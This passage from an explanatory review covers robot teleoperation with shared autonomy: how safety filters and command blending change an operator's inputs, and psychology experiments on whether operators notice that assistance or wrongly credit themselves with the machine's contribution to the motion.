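In practice, this filter blends the driver's command with the robot's fallback command, using about the smallest robot weight that passes the safety check. The blend moves steering, throttle and brake towards the fallback in the same proportion, so a driver who only needed to brake harder may get a steering correction as well.

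### Filtering energy as well as position

A teleoperated robot can become unstable even with no obstacle nearby. Delays between operator and robot are one cause, because a correction can arrive too late to fit the robot's motion. Engineers often guard against instability by requiring passivity, which means the robot's stored energy never rises faster than the input supplies energy. If a motor pushes with 5 newtons while the hand moves at 0.1 m/s in the same direction, the motor supplies half a watt, so the stored energy may rise by at most half a joule per second.

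Notomista and Cai (2021), in *A Safety and Passivity Filter for Robot Teleoperation Systems*, enforce passivity and the position limits together. They add the operator's input to that of an automatic feedback controller and pass the sum through a single optimization, which makes the smallest adjustment that satisfies both constraints. The adjustment applies to the rate at which the input changes, because passivity depends on the input and not only on the robot's state. When neither constraint is active, the executed input converges back to the requested one, so some modification can persist briefly, though designers can make this period very short.

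The paper reports only simulation tests of the method. Operators could find the energy constraint more puzzling than the position constraint, because it could change a command in open space, where no obstacle would explain the change.

### A barrier inside inverse kinematics

A robot arm's hand can be well clear of a shelf while its elbow is about to hit it. Protecting the whole arm means working with joint angles, but operators usually command the position and orientation of the gripper. Inverse kinematics is the calculation that finds joint angles to match. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, put the safety constraint inside that calculation. BarrierIK repeats the following steps, at 90 Hz in their virtual-reality system:

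1. The controller blends the operator's target pose with the robot's own. The robot's weight falls as the two targets move apart.
2. For each obstacle, the software finds the closest point on the arm and subtracts a safety margin from the distance. The result is the barrier h.
3. It calculates how a small change in joint angles, Δθ, would change each barrier, and requires ∇h·Δθ + c₁h + c₂h³ ≥ 0, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The arm may approach an obstacle only slowly when h is small, and must back away if h is negative.
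4. It merges the constraints for all the obstacles into one, using a smooth approximation of the strictest.
5. A solver picks the joint angles that best follow the blended target and keep the motion smooth, subject to that constraint and the joint limits.

An arm with seven joints, like the one in the study, can often move its elbow while the gripper follows the same path. So the filter may change the arm's motion a lot while barely affecting the gripper's, and an operator watching the gripper could miss the change.

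The alternative is a soft penalty, which the solver applies for being near an obstacle and weighs against tracking the target. BarrierIK's constraint should be stricter, but the robot still collided. In automated runs through a shelf frame, on a path designed to clip the edges, the average number of collisions was 44.1 with no obstacle avoidance, 19.3 with a penalty and 16.8 with BarrierIK. With moving obstacles, the averages were 13.4, 1.6 and 2.1. Guler and colleagues report that BarrierIK spent less time in collision than the penalty method and penetrated less deeply, but made the joint motion jerkier.

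BarrierIK attributes the remaining violations to the software's finite steps and to a solver that treats curved constraints as locally straight. The method also doesn't estimate how fast obstacles are moving. The constraint is "hard" only in the problem given to the solver, and the robot's actual motion can still violate it.

### A humanoid at the switchboard

In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset moved the robot's arms to work one of two wall-mounted safety switches with a tool on the robot's right wrist, and the danger was hitting the wrong switch. The legs only kept the robot balanced, and the switches carried no current.

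Before each set of trials, the robot stood still while its head camera recorded the scene. The software built boxes around the switches and walls from image regions selected for that scene, then removed the target switch's box so that the tool could reach the switch. During teleoperation, the filter found the arm-joint speeds closest to the commanded ones that kept the tool at least 5 cm from the remaining boxes. In each cycle, it let the tool cover at most 35% of the remaining distance to that 5 cm boundary. At the nominal 50 cycles a second, a tool approaching at 20 cm/s would keep its full speed until about 1.1 cm from the boundary, so an optimizing filter can act almost as late as a last-resort one.

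The filter also checked each new command at the pose it would produce, and tried a half, a quarter and an eighth of the step if the full one failed. If none passed, the arm held still. If the tool reached the boundary and the operator kept pushing inwards, a latched response returned the arm to its starting pose, where it waited for the operator to recalibrate and resume.

The operator actuated the target switch in 10 of 12 rounds and never actuated the wrong one. Both failures came when the operator changed targets and couldn't properly reach the new one from where the robot stood. In each round, the operator also deliberately pushed towards the wrong switch, which triggered an automatic return in 11 of the 12.

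How often the filter changed commands depended heavily on where the robot stood. With the same operator and task, it changed 8.45% of eligible commands when the tool started 28.5 cm from the protected switch and 26.78% when it started 12.3 cm away, so the operator had noticeably less authority from the closer position. In one round from that position, the filter changed 583 commands, nearly 12 seconds' worth at the nominal rate, before the tool came closest to its target.

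Most holds lasted no more than two cycles, but one lasted 61 seconds. The tool had moved past the edge of a box into a position that the geometry code couldn't handle. Because the arm didn't move, the problem persisted, and the hold ended only when the operator requested a manual return.

### When a filter follows a blend

Guler and colleagues placed their filter after the blend to catch unsafe mixtures like the one in the pillar example, but the operator then sees the combined effect of the blend and the filter.

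Suppose the operator commands 10 cm/s straight ahead, written (10, 0) for forward and leftward speed. As in the earlier cup example, a blend with α = 0.4 changes this to (8.4, 3.2). A panel stands 3 cm ahead, so a filter using the rule from the wall example caps the forward speed at 6 cm/s. The robot executes (6, 3.2), which points about 28 degrees to the left, compared with about 21 degrees for the blend alone. The filter turns the hand's motion further towards the cup, although it only reduces the forward speed and has no information about the cup.

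The operator can't tell from the motion what the blend and the filter each did, because a blend with α = 0.8 and a robot command of (5, 4) would produce exactly the same motion with no filter. The difference matters because the operator should steer firmly towards the right goal if the blend has inferred the wrong one, but pushing harder won't help if the filter is slowing the hand near a panel.

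The two layers' changes can also cancel out. If the blend adds leftward speed, turning (10, 0) into (10, 3.2), and the filter removes all leftward speed because an obstacle is touching the hand's left side, the robot executes (10, 0). The input modification is then zero, even though both layers changed the command.

A filter doesn't settle the disagreement behind an unsafe blend, either. In the pillar example, the safe command closest to the average is often just a slower version of it. The operator steers to the right the whole time but sees the robot creep straight ahead and stop.

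Developers can tell the layers' effects apart by logging the operator's command, the blended command and the executed command. Operators need a display to do the same. The headset panel in the electrical-switching system distinguishes "environment-filtered" commands from "native-limited" ones, which the arm's ordinary limits changed. It also counts the corrected steps, but Liu and colleagues don't say that it shows the size or direction of the corrections.

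### What the guarantee depends on

The mathematical guarantee of safety applies to a model of the robot and its surroundings. Hobbs and colleagues note that it no longer holds if the real system departs significantly from that model. In the wall example, suppose the brakes deliver 80 cm/s² instead of 100. The last-resort filter still starts braking 2 cm from the wall, but the hand now needs 2.5 cm to stop, so it hits the wall at about 9 cm/s.

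Perception matters just as much. If the camera places the wall 1 cm too far away, the last-resort filter brakes 1 cm from the real wall, and the hand hits it at 14 cm/s. The optimizing filter does better because its speed cap has fallen to 2 cm/s by the time of contact. A safety margin can absorb small errors of both kinds. In the electrical-switching trials, the commanded pose never crossed the 5 cm boundary, but the real arm lagged behind its commands and crossed it by up to 1 mm.

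The barrier must also suit the robot. Distance alone works in the wall example because the hand is slow. At 120 cm/s, the same rule would start clipping 60 cm from the wall, but the hand needs 72 cm to stop and would hit the wall at about 49 cm/s. A valid barrier for that robot has to include both speed and distance. If the barrier is learned, someone has to verify the network separately. The racing filter's network was not verified in this way, and the evidence for its safety is that it almost never failed in testing.

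Even a valid barrier covers only the hazards its designers included. When Liu and colleagues simulated a robot hand pressing a button, a filter that exempted the whole target let the middle finger press against the button's guard. A stricter version that exempted only the index fingertip prevented this.

Notomista and Cai prove that their filter keeps the robot safe and passive as long as the optimization always has a solution, meaning a command that satisfies both constraints. If no such command exists, the designer has to choose what the robot does next, and holding still isn't always safe.

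Bad sensor data can make the filter itself dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a failed navigation sensor could lead the F-16's system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system's requirements therefore forbid an automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed, which leaves the pilot without this protection when other things may also be going wrong.

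## Can operators tell how much of the motion is theirs?

An operator can be wrong about their share of a movement only if that share has a true value. A developer can calculate the share from the logs of blended teleoperation in at least four ways, which sometimes give different results.

### Four measures of one movement

In the two-cup example, the operator commands (10, 0), or 10 cm/s straight ahead, and the robot commands (6, 8). Blending them with an arbitration weight of 0.4 gives (8.4, 3.2).

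The weight α is a measure of how authority is shared. If the operator added 5 cm/s to the right, the executed command would gain 3 cm/s to the right, as long as the added input didn't change α or the robot's own command.

The angle between the operator's command and the executed command measures how far the controller turned the motion. Collier, Narayan and Admoni, whose study of a shared robot arm appeared earlier, calculate it as

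θ = atan2(|u × u_op|, u · u_op)

where u is the executed command and u_op the operator's. Here that is atan2(32, 84), or about 21 degrees.

The two commands here differ by (−1.6, 3.2) cm/s, so the input modification, ‖u − u_op‖, is about 3.6 cm/s. Unlike the angle, it includes changes in speed. One reason *Safety with Agency* gives for keeping it small is that this protects the driver's agency.

The counterfactual difference is the distance between where the robot is and where it would be if it had carried out the operator's commands unaltered. With constant commands, the difference reaches 7.2 cm after two seconds. This comes closest to measuring what the help achieved, but it assumes the operator would have sent the same commands without help. An operator without help would have seen the gripper heading past the cup and steered left, so replaying the logged commands may not show where the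 operator would have ended up.

The measures come apart as soon as the example changes:

| Two seconds of motion, operator commanding (10, 0) | α | Angle | Input modification | Counterfactual difference at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot commands (6, 8) | 0.4 | 21° | 3.6 cm/s | 7.2 cm |
| Robot commands (8, 4) | 0.8 | 21° | 3.6 cm/s | 7.2 cm |
| Robot also commands (10, 0) | 0.4 | 0° | 0 | 0 |
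| Robot pulls left for one second, then equally to the right | 0.4 | 21° | 3.6 cm/s | 3.2 cm |
| No blend, but a filter halves the speed | none | 0° | 5 cm/s | 10 cm |

The operator's share of the motion can differ from the operator's weight in the blend, 1 − α. In the original blend, that weight was 60%, but the operator's command supplied 6 of the 8.4 cm/s of forward speed, about 71%, and none of the leftward speed. When both commands point straight ahead, an operator who claims all of the motion is right by three of the measures and wrong by the fourth.

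So the operator's share can't be expressed as a single percentage. A researcher testing whether operators judge their share correctly has to specify whether they are judging how much the robot changed their command or how far it would have followed a different one.

### Comparing two grasps

Collier and colleagues directly tested whether people can perceive α. The 24 participants steered a seven-joint arm with a joystick, tilting it to move the gripper horizontally and twisting it to move the gripper up or down. The robot's own command pointed straight to a position just in front of the object. When participants were satisfied with the gripper's position, they pressed a button, and the gripper moved forward about two inches and closed.

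In each of five rounds, participants grasped the same small can of tomato paste twice without knowing α for either grasp. The second grasp used an α of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the two grasps differed in α by 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Each of these α values and each difference occurred once. Participants then said which grasp had more assistance, or that the two were equal.

At differences of 0.2 or more, more participants gave the right answer than a wrong one. At 0.1, most called the two grasps equal. The average participant got three of the five rounds right, and everyone got at least one. Random guessing among the three answers would average 1.7 right, so participants were perceiving some difference. Each person faced each difference only once, so the threshold between 0.1 and 0.2 applies to the group rather than to any particular operator.

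It is also unlikely to be a fixed property of α. When the operator's and robot's commands have equal speeds, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the arm's direction of motion by about 6 degrees if the commands point 30 degrees apart, but by only about 1 degree if they point 5 degrees apart. A participant who aimed well therefore had very little change in direction to notice.

### Felt control as the robot's weight rises

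After the second grasp in each pair, participants rated four statements about their sense of agency on a five-point scale. One was that the arm moved just as they wanted, "as if it was obeying my will". Ratings on all four fell as α rose.

On every statement, ratings dropped significantly as α rose from 0.25 to 0.5 and again from 0.5 to 0.75, but didn't differ significantly between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1. With 24 people, the study could easily have missed a small difference. Still, sharing control with a robot that had a quarter of the weight seems to have felt much like manual control.

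People also tended to feel more in control when the gripper took a longer path (r = 0.52), which Collier and colleagues interpret as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. However, α probably explains much of this correlation, since a low α gives the operator more control and leaves their detours uncorrected. In some trials with a high α, the path was close to the shortest possible and the average agency rating was still above the neutral point of 3.

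Agency ratings were mostly below 3 in the trials with the largest average angles between the operator's command and the executed command. Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could monitor this angle during use to estimate the operator's feeling of agency, though not their explicit judgement of it. Monitoring the angle would also fail to detect when an arm slows down without changing direction.

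Not every kind of assistance reduces operators' sense of control. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study of two-handed teleoperation, "affective guidance" did not lower operators' ratings of control. The researchers warn, though, that people who are unaware of shifts in authority may struggle against an active assistant until they adapt.

### The dial

In the second half of Collier and colleagues' study, participants had a dial that set α. A screen showed the current level as a percentage and a progress bar. Each person made eight grasps, four of a thin water bottle and four of a golf ball on a tee, which needs more precise alignment. They could turn the dial before or during a grasp, and the experimenters told them speed didn't matter.

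The dial started at 0.5 each time, and the average α was at or close to 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 trials. It was around 1 in 20.3% of trials and exactly 0 in 4.7%. In two thirds of the trials, participants didn't change α during the grasp, and in nearly all the others they changed it only once. Only 15.6% of trials included a change of at least 0.2, the smallest difference that most people had noticed in the paired grasps.

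People may have been content with an even split, or the default may have drawn them towards 0.5, as Collier and colleagues acknowledge. They also suspect that using a dial while steering an arm took too much attention. Different starting values would have helped to separate a preference for 0.5 from a reluctance to touch the dial. The results show that people given a visible, adjustable share rarely adjusted it in mid-movement, but they are weak evidence of whether people would have recognised an α of 0.5 without the screen.

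Participants in the study knew that assistance existed. In training, they saw a diagram of how their commands and the robot's combine, and they practised with the percentage on the screen. In the perception test, they compared two consecutive grasps of the same object, whereas an operator at work usually has no second grasp to compare. The robot also had the correct goal, so participants never saw it head for the wrong object, which would have made its assistance obvious. No participant had to estimate the robot's absolute share of the motion, such as "about 40%".

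### Rating control without a comparison

Two virtual reality studies come closer to asking for an absolute estimate. In both, two people share one virtual body, and its hand appears at a weighted average of their real hand positions. Blended teleoperation uses the same arithmetic, with a robot in place of the second person.

In *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues, 2019), 12 pairs of men made 135 short reaches each, with weights of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Participants knew they were sharing the body but did not know their weight on a given reach. After each reach, they rated how much they had felt in control, from 1 to 7. In the free task, each person chose which of four spheres to touch. In the target task, both people saw the same sphere highlighted, and a further task also gave them a path to follow.

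Ratings rose steadily with the true weight. Someone who converted their weight directly to the scale would answer 1 at 0%, 4 at 50% and 7 at 100%. The straight line fitted to the free task is close to this, at 1.8, 4.2 and 6.6. The line for the target task gives 2.9, 4.8 and 6.7, so when both people were reaching for the same sphere, someone with no control gave roughly the rating that would correspond to 30%.

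Fribourg and colleagues conclude that people are good at estimating their real level of control except when they can anticipate the movement. That is generous, because participants were asked how much control they felt and never had to estimate a weight. They may also have been responding to the visible gap between their real hand and the virtual one, which correlated strongly with felt control (about −0.84 in every task). This gap equals the partner's weight times the distance between the two people's hands. A participant with 25% control sees a 15 cm gap when the hands are 20 cm apart, but at most 3 cm when both people reach the same way and stay within 4 cm of each other. The gap also shrinks when operator and robot both head for the cup, so the operator has much less to see even though the weight is the same.

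People who scored higher on a questionnaire about believing that they control the events in their lives gave ratings that changed more steeply with the weight. Fribourg and colleagues advise considerable caution about this result because there is little earlier work on it.

*ShareYourReality* (Venkatraj, Meijer and colleagues, 2024) found no such sensitivity. Across 20 pairs, ratings of control on a seven-point scale averaged 4.05, 3.97 and 3.96 at weights of 25, 50 and 75%. The task mattered much more, with ratings averaging 4.53 when the pair had a common target and 3.45 when each person could choose among five cubes.

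Differences between the two studies might explain the conflict. Fribourg and colleagues included 0% and 100%, and started every reach with the participant in full control, so people regularly experienced the extremes. Venkatraj and colleagues did neither, and they suggest that participants lacked a reference point for judging absolute levels. Some of their participants also seem to have thought the question was about success in the task. The conditions in Venkatraj and colleagues' study are perhaps more realistic for a robot operator who has never used the arm unaided.

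In the interviews, only 21 of the 40 participants said they had been aware of sharing the virtual hand during the common-target task, although the experimenters had told all of them that they would. The others realised only when their choices began to conflict with their partner's. Until then they had put the mismatch down to "glitches" or "delays", and one thought it was an algorithm. In half the trials, the controllers vibrated whenever the two people's real hands overlapped, but nobody had explained the signal. Several participants didn't work out what it meant, and one said it seemed to be malfunctioning.

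### Unnoticed changes to a person's own movement

Psychologists have long studied how far a visible movement can differ from the one a person made before that person notices.

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, had people draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed the line as drawn by a computer, which sometimes turned it 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to one side. People steered their hand the other way to compensate, so the line looked straight. But when asked which way their hand had moved, they grossly underestimated how far it had deviated, and nine of the 13 got the direction wrong. They did no better when they drew the direction with their eyes closed.

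People can also miss larger rotations. In the tracking task of *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, people noticed a rotation of 60 degrees but didn't distinguish 20 degrees from none, even though the 20-degree rotation made their tracking worse. In *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories*, people walked in virtual reality while the display turned their path by up to 30 degrees. On average, they stopped accepting the movement as their own at about 14.7 degrees, or 16.7 degrees when they were also doing a second task. That difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.063), but at deviations of 10 and 15 degrees, people doing the second task were significantly more likely to accept the altered path as their own.

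Virtual-reality designers use such limits deliberately. In hand redirection, the software draws the virtual hand slightly away from the real one, which can let a single physical block stand in for several virtual ones. The detection threshold is the offset at which people start to notice. Zenner and Krüger (2019) concluded in *Detection Thresholds for Hand Redirection in Virtual Reality* that redirection can go unnoticed, but only within a narrow range. Their estimates are intentionally cautious lower bounds.

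There's no single threshold for noticing that a movement has been altered. *Examining Effects of Technique Awareness on the Detection of Remapped Hands*, by Benda, Rheault and colleagues, lists published limits, including 4.5 degrees in each direction for gradually warping the hand's path. *Modeling the Impact of Visual Stimuli on Redirection Noticeability with Gaze Behavior* (2025) cites an experiment by Burns and colleagues in which the limit was 19.1 degrees, or 19 cm, during a game. According to *Rewiring Perceived Doability in VR* (2026), limits also depend on the direction of movement and on whether people see the discrepancy live or in a replay.

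Much of the variation may come from what participants know. In most threshold experiments, the researchers tell participants about the manipulation and ask about it on every trial. Benda and colleagues compared that procedure with two in which participants weren't told about the manipulation. Their 77 participants moved coloured objects to match patterns while the software raised the virtual hand's speed in steps from normal to five times normal. Twenty-one knew about the change and said after each trial whether the speed felt normal. Another 28 believed the study was about how people search for objects, and thought aloud as they worked. The experimenters planted a few obvious glitches early on to encourage this group to report anything odd. The remaining 28 were warned to look out for something unexpected, but weren't told what it was.

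The informed group called the speed abnormal half the time when it was 1.47 times normal. The uninformed group first commented on the speed at 3.37 times normal on average, and the warned group at 2.70 times, which was not a significant improvement. Of the 56 people in those two groups, 12 never noticed, even at five times normal speed.

The figures of 1.47 and 3.37 aren't quite comparable, because the first is a point on a fitted curve and the second is an average of first remarks. On average, the informed group first answered "not normal" at 1.39. Thinking aloud also delays reports, and ten of the 56 said afterwards that they had noticed but hadn't mentioned it. But the 3.37 average leaves out the people who never noticed, which makes the uninformed group look more perceptive than it was. The speed also rose gradually, and a sudden jump to three times normal might well have been obvious.

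### From virtual hands to robot arms

The 21-degree turn in the cup example is well above the limit for hand warping and above the average for walkers, but it's about the same as the rotation that went unnoticed in the tracking task. So we can't tell from these thresholds whether an operator would notice the turn.

The virtual-reality thresholds also depend on a person feeling where their real hand is and expecting the virtual hand to be there. A joystick moves a few centimetres while the gripper travels half a metre, so the operator has no felt gripper position to compare with what they see. This might make a deviation harder to notice, and the thresholds probably apply best to systems in which a robot copies the operator's tracked hand. Even in those systems, a robot lags and drifts in ways that a virtual hand need not, so an operator who sees a mismatch can easily attribute it to the equipment,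 as the pairs who blamed glitches did.

A blend that has inferred the right goal also turns the gripper towards it, whereas Fourneret and Jeannerod's computer turned the line away from where people wanted it to go, so they had to work against it. Benda and colleagues cite an experiment by Debarba and colleagues in which people were less likely to detect an altered hand movement when the alteration made the task easier. If that holds for robots, operators will be slowest to notice assistance when it's working well. Many of these experiments used constant rotations, but a blend's correction changes from moment to moment with the inferred goal. It's hard to say whether that makes the correction easier to notice.

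For safety filters, the relevant limit is how much a movement can slow down before the operator notices. Benda and colleagues list a lower limit of about 0.76 times normal speed for informed people whose virtual hand moved less than their real one. Taken at face value, this limit would put the first noticeable slowing in the earlier wall example at about 7.6 cm from the wall, after the filter had been active for 2.4 cm. An operator who didn't know about the filter might notice even later. Benda and colleagues tested only speeding up, so their results give no figure for uninformed people whose hand slows down.

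Operators can also notice a change without knowing its cause. Benda and colleagues counted participants as having detected the altered speed if they mentioned any side effect, such as trouble placing the objects. An operator who made the same remark about a robot arm would have noticed a problem but might still blame their own clumsiness.

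## Why do operators take credit for motion the machine produced?

An operator can't feel the arbitration weight, so they have to use other evidence to judge who moved the robot. The two main sources psychologists have proposed are how closely the movement a person sees matches the one they predicted, and how well the task went.

### Prediction and inference

According to the comparator model, the brain predicts the sensory feedback that each motor command should produce. If the actual feedback matches the prediction, the person feels that they produced the movement. A mismatch weakens this feeling, and a large enough mismatch removes it. Psychologists have used the model to explain delusions of control in schizophrenia, in which a patient feels that someone else is moving their body. The model implies that assistance should reduce an operator's feeling of control whenever it noticeably changes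 the motion.

The comparator model does not easily explain why people feel control over movements they never made. In an experiment by Wegner and colleagues, participants stood still in front of a mirror while the arms of a helper behind them moved where their own would be. Participants who heard an instruction before each movement reported some control over the helper's hands, although they had sent no motor command from which the movement could be predicted.

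Wegner argues that people infer they caused an event when their intention comes before it, fits it and is its most likely cause. An operator who intends to reach the cup and sees the arm go there meets the first two conditions. The third is also easy to meet if nothing draws attention to the robot's contribution.

*The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) describes a related process called goal-directed inference. People usually get good results when they control something, so they infer from good results that they are in control. The inference fails when a machine produces the good results.

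Moore and Fletcher's cue integration theory combines the two accounts. As Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, explain it, people weight each cue by its reliability. A simple version with two cues is

felt control = w × comparison + (1 − w) × outcome

where w = (1/σ_c²) / (1/σ_c² + 1/σ_o²), and σ_c and σ_o measure how noisy the comparison and outcome cues are. Suppose help makes the motion match the operator's prediction less well but improves the result. With invented scores between 0 and 1, the formula gives:

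| | Comparison | Outcome | Felt control, reliable comparison (w = 0.9) | Felt control, unreliable comparison (w = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| With help | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

The same help lowers felt control when the comparison is reliable and raises it when the comparison is noisy. Because the theory allows both outcomes, researchers can fit it to almost any result after the fact unless they measure the reliability of each cue separately.

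### The dot that ignored wrong turns

Wen and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other with a program that improved people's results while reducing their control. Seventeen students steered a dot that moved across a screen at a constant 124 mm per second. Each press of the left or right key turned it by 10 degrees, and holding the key down turned it faster. The students had to get the dot into a 31 mm square in one corner as quickly as possible.

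The dot responded to each key press after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. At the longest delay it travelled 87 mm before responding, nearly three times the width of the target, so it was easy to steer too far. In half of the 60 trials, the program executed every command. In the other half, whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the target's direction, the program discarded any command that would turn it away from the target. This assistance worked more like a safety filter than a blend because it blocked commands but never added any.

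The experimenters didn't tell the students about this help, but did warn that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control. After each trial, the students rated how much control they'd had over the dot, from 1 to 9.

| Delay | Key presses discarded in assisted trials | Time to reach the target with help | Felt control with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | no significant difference | no significant difference |
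| 400 ms | 43.5% | shorter | higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | shorter | higher |

At the longest delay, the program discarded half of the students' key presses, yet they felt more in control. If they had relied mainly on comparing their commands with the dot's motion, losing so many commands should have lowered their ratings. They also pressed the keys less often with help than without it, so they don't seem to have been struggling to get a response. When the experimenters asked afterwards whether they had noticed any rule behind the missing responses, only one student reported that many commands had no effect while the dot was heading towards the target.

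Comparison still played a part. Ratings fell as the delay grew, and they correlated more strongly with delay (−0.38 on average) than with help (0.14). With help and a 400-millisecond delay, the students did at least about as well as they did without help at 100 milliseconds, but they felt less in control.

Wen and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect of help on felt control came through better performance. In their simplified statistical model, help had a coefficient of 0.13 through performance and none directly. They acknowledge that this can't establish causation, because they measured both performance and felt control as outcomes.

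The higher ratings may not have been mistaken. If "under my control" means that the dot goes where I want, the students did have more control with help. They were wrong about how closely the dot followed their key presses, and the interview is better evidence of that than the ratings are.

### Lucky successes and announced help

In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) made success largely a matter of luck. Their 22 participants steered a similar dot, with no help, towards a square that switched between white and blue at random intervals of half a second to two seconds. Reaching the square counted as a success if it was white and a failure if it was blue. Participants averaged about 50 successes and 48 failures in 120 trials, and the remaining trials ended when the dot hit an obstacle.

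Successful and failed attempts took about the same time and the same number of key presses, but people reported more control after a success. The difference was larger with four obstacles than with one. Oishi and colleagues suggest a self-serving bias, in which people credit their own skill when they succeed at a hard task and blame something else when they fail. The researchers had told participants that the program might ignore some key presses, which it never did, and this may have given people an excuse for failing.

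Participants gave their rating just after the word "Success" or "Fail" appeared, so the result may have changed their judgement of the attempt without affecting how it felt at the time. Similarly, an operator who has just closed the gripper on a cup knows the reach succeeded before thinking about who steered.

People can misjudge their control even when they know they are being helped. Oishi and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura, who repeated the assisted dot task but displayed a message before each trial stating whether the computer would help. Participants still felt more in control when it helped.

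Wen and colleagues describe a similar result by Metcalfe and Greene, whose participants used a mouse to catch falling Xs. In a "magic" condition, the game counted near misses as catches. Participants' judgements of control followed their performance even when they knew that much of their improvement came from an outside source. But a message at the start of a trial doesn't identify which commands the computer will discard, so a person who believes the message still has no way to subtract the computer's contribution.

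### How much help people absorb

The dot task compared help with no help. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) instead varied the amount of help across two experiments with 30 people each. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar whose width kept changing. The computer reduced the cursor's distance from the centre by a set percentage, and the experimenters didn't mention this.

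Such help is a linear blend of positions, with the centre of the bar as the robot's command and α equal to 0.33 or 0.9. If the joystick would put the cursor 3 cm from the centre, the cursor appears 2 cm away with 33% automation and 3 mm away with 90%.

People felt more in control of the cursor at 33% automation than under manual control. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, their sense of control didn't differ significantly from manual control. It was lower at 95%, and also under full automation, when the joystick had no effect. But they rated their performance much higher than under manual control at every level of automation, even when they felt less in control.

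Ueda and colleagues explain the drop above 90% with cue integration. At low levels of automation, people can't easily tell how far the cursor has strayed from their own movement, so they judge their control by the good result. At 95%, the difference is too large to miss. Consistent with this explanation, felt control fell as the gap between the joystick's position and the displayed cursor grew, but Ueda and colleagues found this in an analysis after the experiment and say it needs a direct test.

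The size of the gap depended on the participants as well as the automation. Their joystick movements strayed further from the bar at higher levels of automation, probably because a 5 cm error looks like 5 mm at 90% automation and gives the person little to correct. A blend that makes tracking look better can therefore make the operator's input worse, which increases the amount the blend has to correct.

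The procedure also made the help hard to notice. The cursor stayed hidden for the first five seconds of each trial so that participants would not see it start moving by itself, and it disappeared if they stopped moving the joystick for more than a second. The 90% limit might therefore be lower for an operator who can let go of the stick.

Limerick and colleagues review a 2012 study by Coyle and colleagues that found a much lower limit for computer pointing, though with a different measure. The study measured intentional binding, the tendency to judge the interval between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. Participants clicked a target with a mouse while the computer gave their pointing mild, medium or strong help, then estimated the time between the click and a tone. Binding persisted with mild help, even though people knew that the level of help varied. It fell significantly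 with medium and strong help, including when the computer correctly carried out what the person intended.

Researchers often treat binding as an indirect sign of agency, but they disagree about whether it measures the same thing as a self-reported rating. A person might say they were in control while their time estimates suggest otherwise. Ueda and colleagues' 90% is therefore not directly comparable with Coyle and colleagues' limit, and neither should be used as a general limit for α.

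A joystick study by Kumar and Srinivasan, in the same review, suggests that success matters for binding too. When participants missed the target, binding decreased as the automation took more control of the movement, but it didn't follow this pattern when they hit the target.

Automation that takes over whole steps seems to have a different effect. In a flight simulator study by Berberian and colleagues, participants had to avoid another aircraft by choosing a new heading, dialling it in and pressing a button to engage it. As the automation took over more of these steps, participants reported less control. They handed over decisions as well as accuracy, whereas the people tracking the bar were always steering. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) cites other experiments in which people felt more agency when they had more actions to choose from.

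### Shared bodies and assisted hands

In the shared-hand study by Fribourg and colleagues, people who had no control still reported having some control when both partners were reaching for the same sphere. One said, "I wondered if it was actually me who had moved the arm".

Both accounts can explain this. Participants intended to reach the sphere and the hand reached it, so Wegner's conditions held. They also moved in much the same way whether or not they had control, so the hand they saw roughly matched the one they felt. A shared target wasn't enough by itself. People with no control gave significantly lower ratings when they also had to trace a set path to the same sphere, perhaps because tracing made them watch the hand more closely.

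In *The Sense of Agency, Sense of Body Ownership*, a 2022 poster, Takechi, Nakamura and colleagues replaced the second person with a robot. Twenty people picked up balls with a robotic arm that followed a tracker on their hand. The experimenters set the weight of the user's input to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and the robot aimed either for the user's ball or for the one next to it.

Felt control generally rose with the user's weight, but its median was slightly higher at 75% than at 100%. Takechi and colleagues suggest that a little help made people feel they controlled the arm better. This is possible, but the poster reports no significant difference between the two weights, so it is safer to conclude that giving the robot a quarter of the weight did not clearly reduce felt control.

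In *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (Davis, Abbott and Stuart, 2025), users could feel the machine act. Twenty people without limb differences wore a shoulder harness connected to a motor that simulated the cable of a body-powered artificial hand. Moving the shoulder closed a virtual gripper. When an object began to slip, participants had to stop it as quickly as possible. In seven of the eight conditions, the machine also closed the gripper by 8 mm over 200 milliseconds, starting between 0 and 600 milliseconds after the slip began. The simulated cable transmitted the resulting grip force to the shoulder.

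Immediate help reduced the slip by 25 cm on average, while help after 500 milliseconds reduced it by only 2.5 cm. Participants felt most in control, on average, when help came after 400 or 500 milliseconds, close to their median reaction time of 380 milliseconds. They felt less in control when help came well before they could react, and there was weaker evidence (p = 0.061) that late help had the same effect. A few participants reported feeling highly in control and failed to identify the help when it coincided with their own reactions, perhaps because they mistook the machine's movement for theirs.

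Most participants noticed the help, however, and every assisted condition scored below the unassisted one. Better performance didn't raise felt control as it had in the dot task. Davis and colleagues attribute this to the cable, which gave people such direct control and feedback that they didn't need to judge their control from the result. At 600 milliseconds the help didn't significantly reduce the slip, yet participants thought it had improved their performance.

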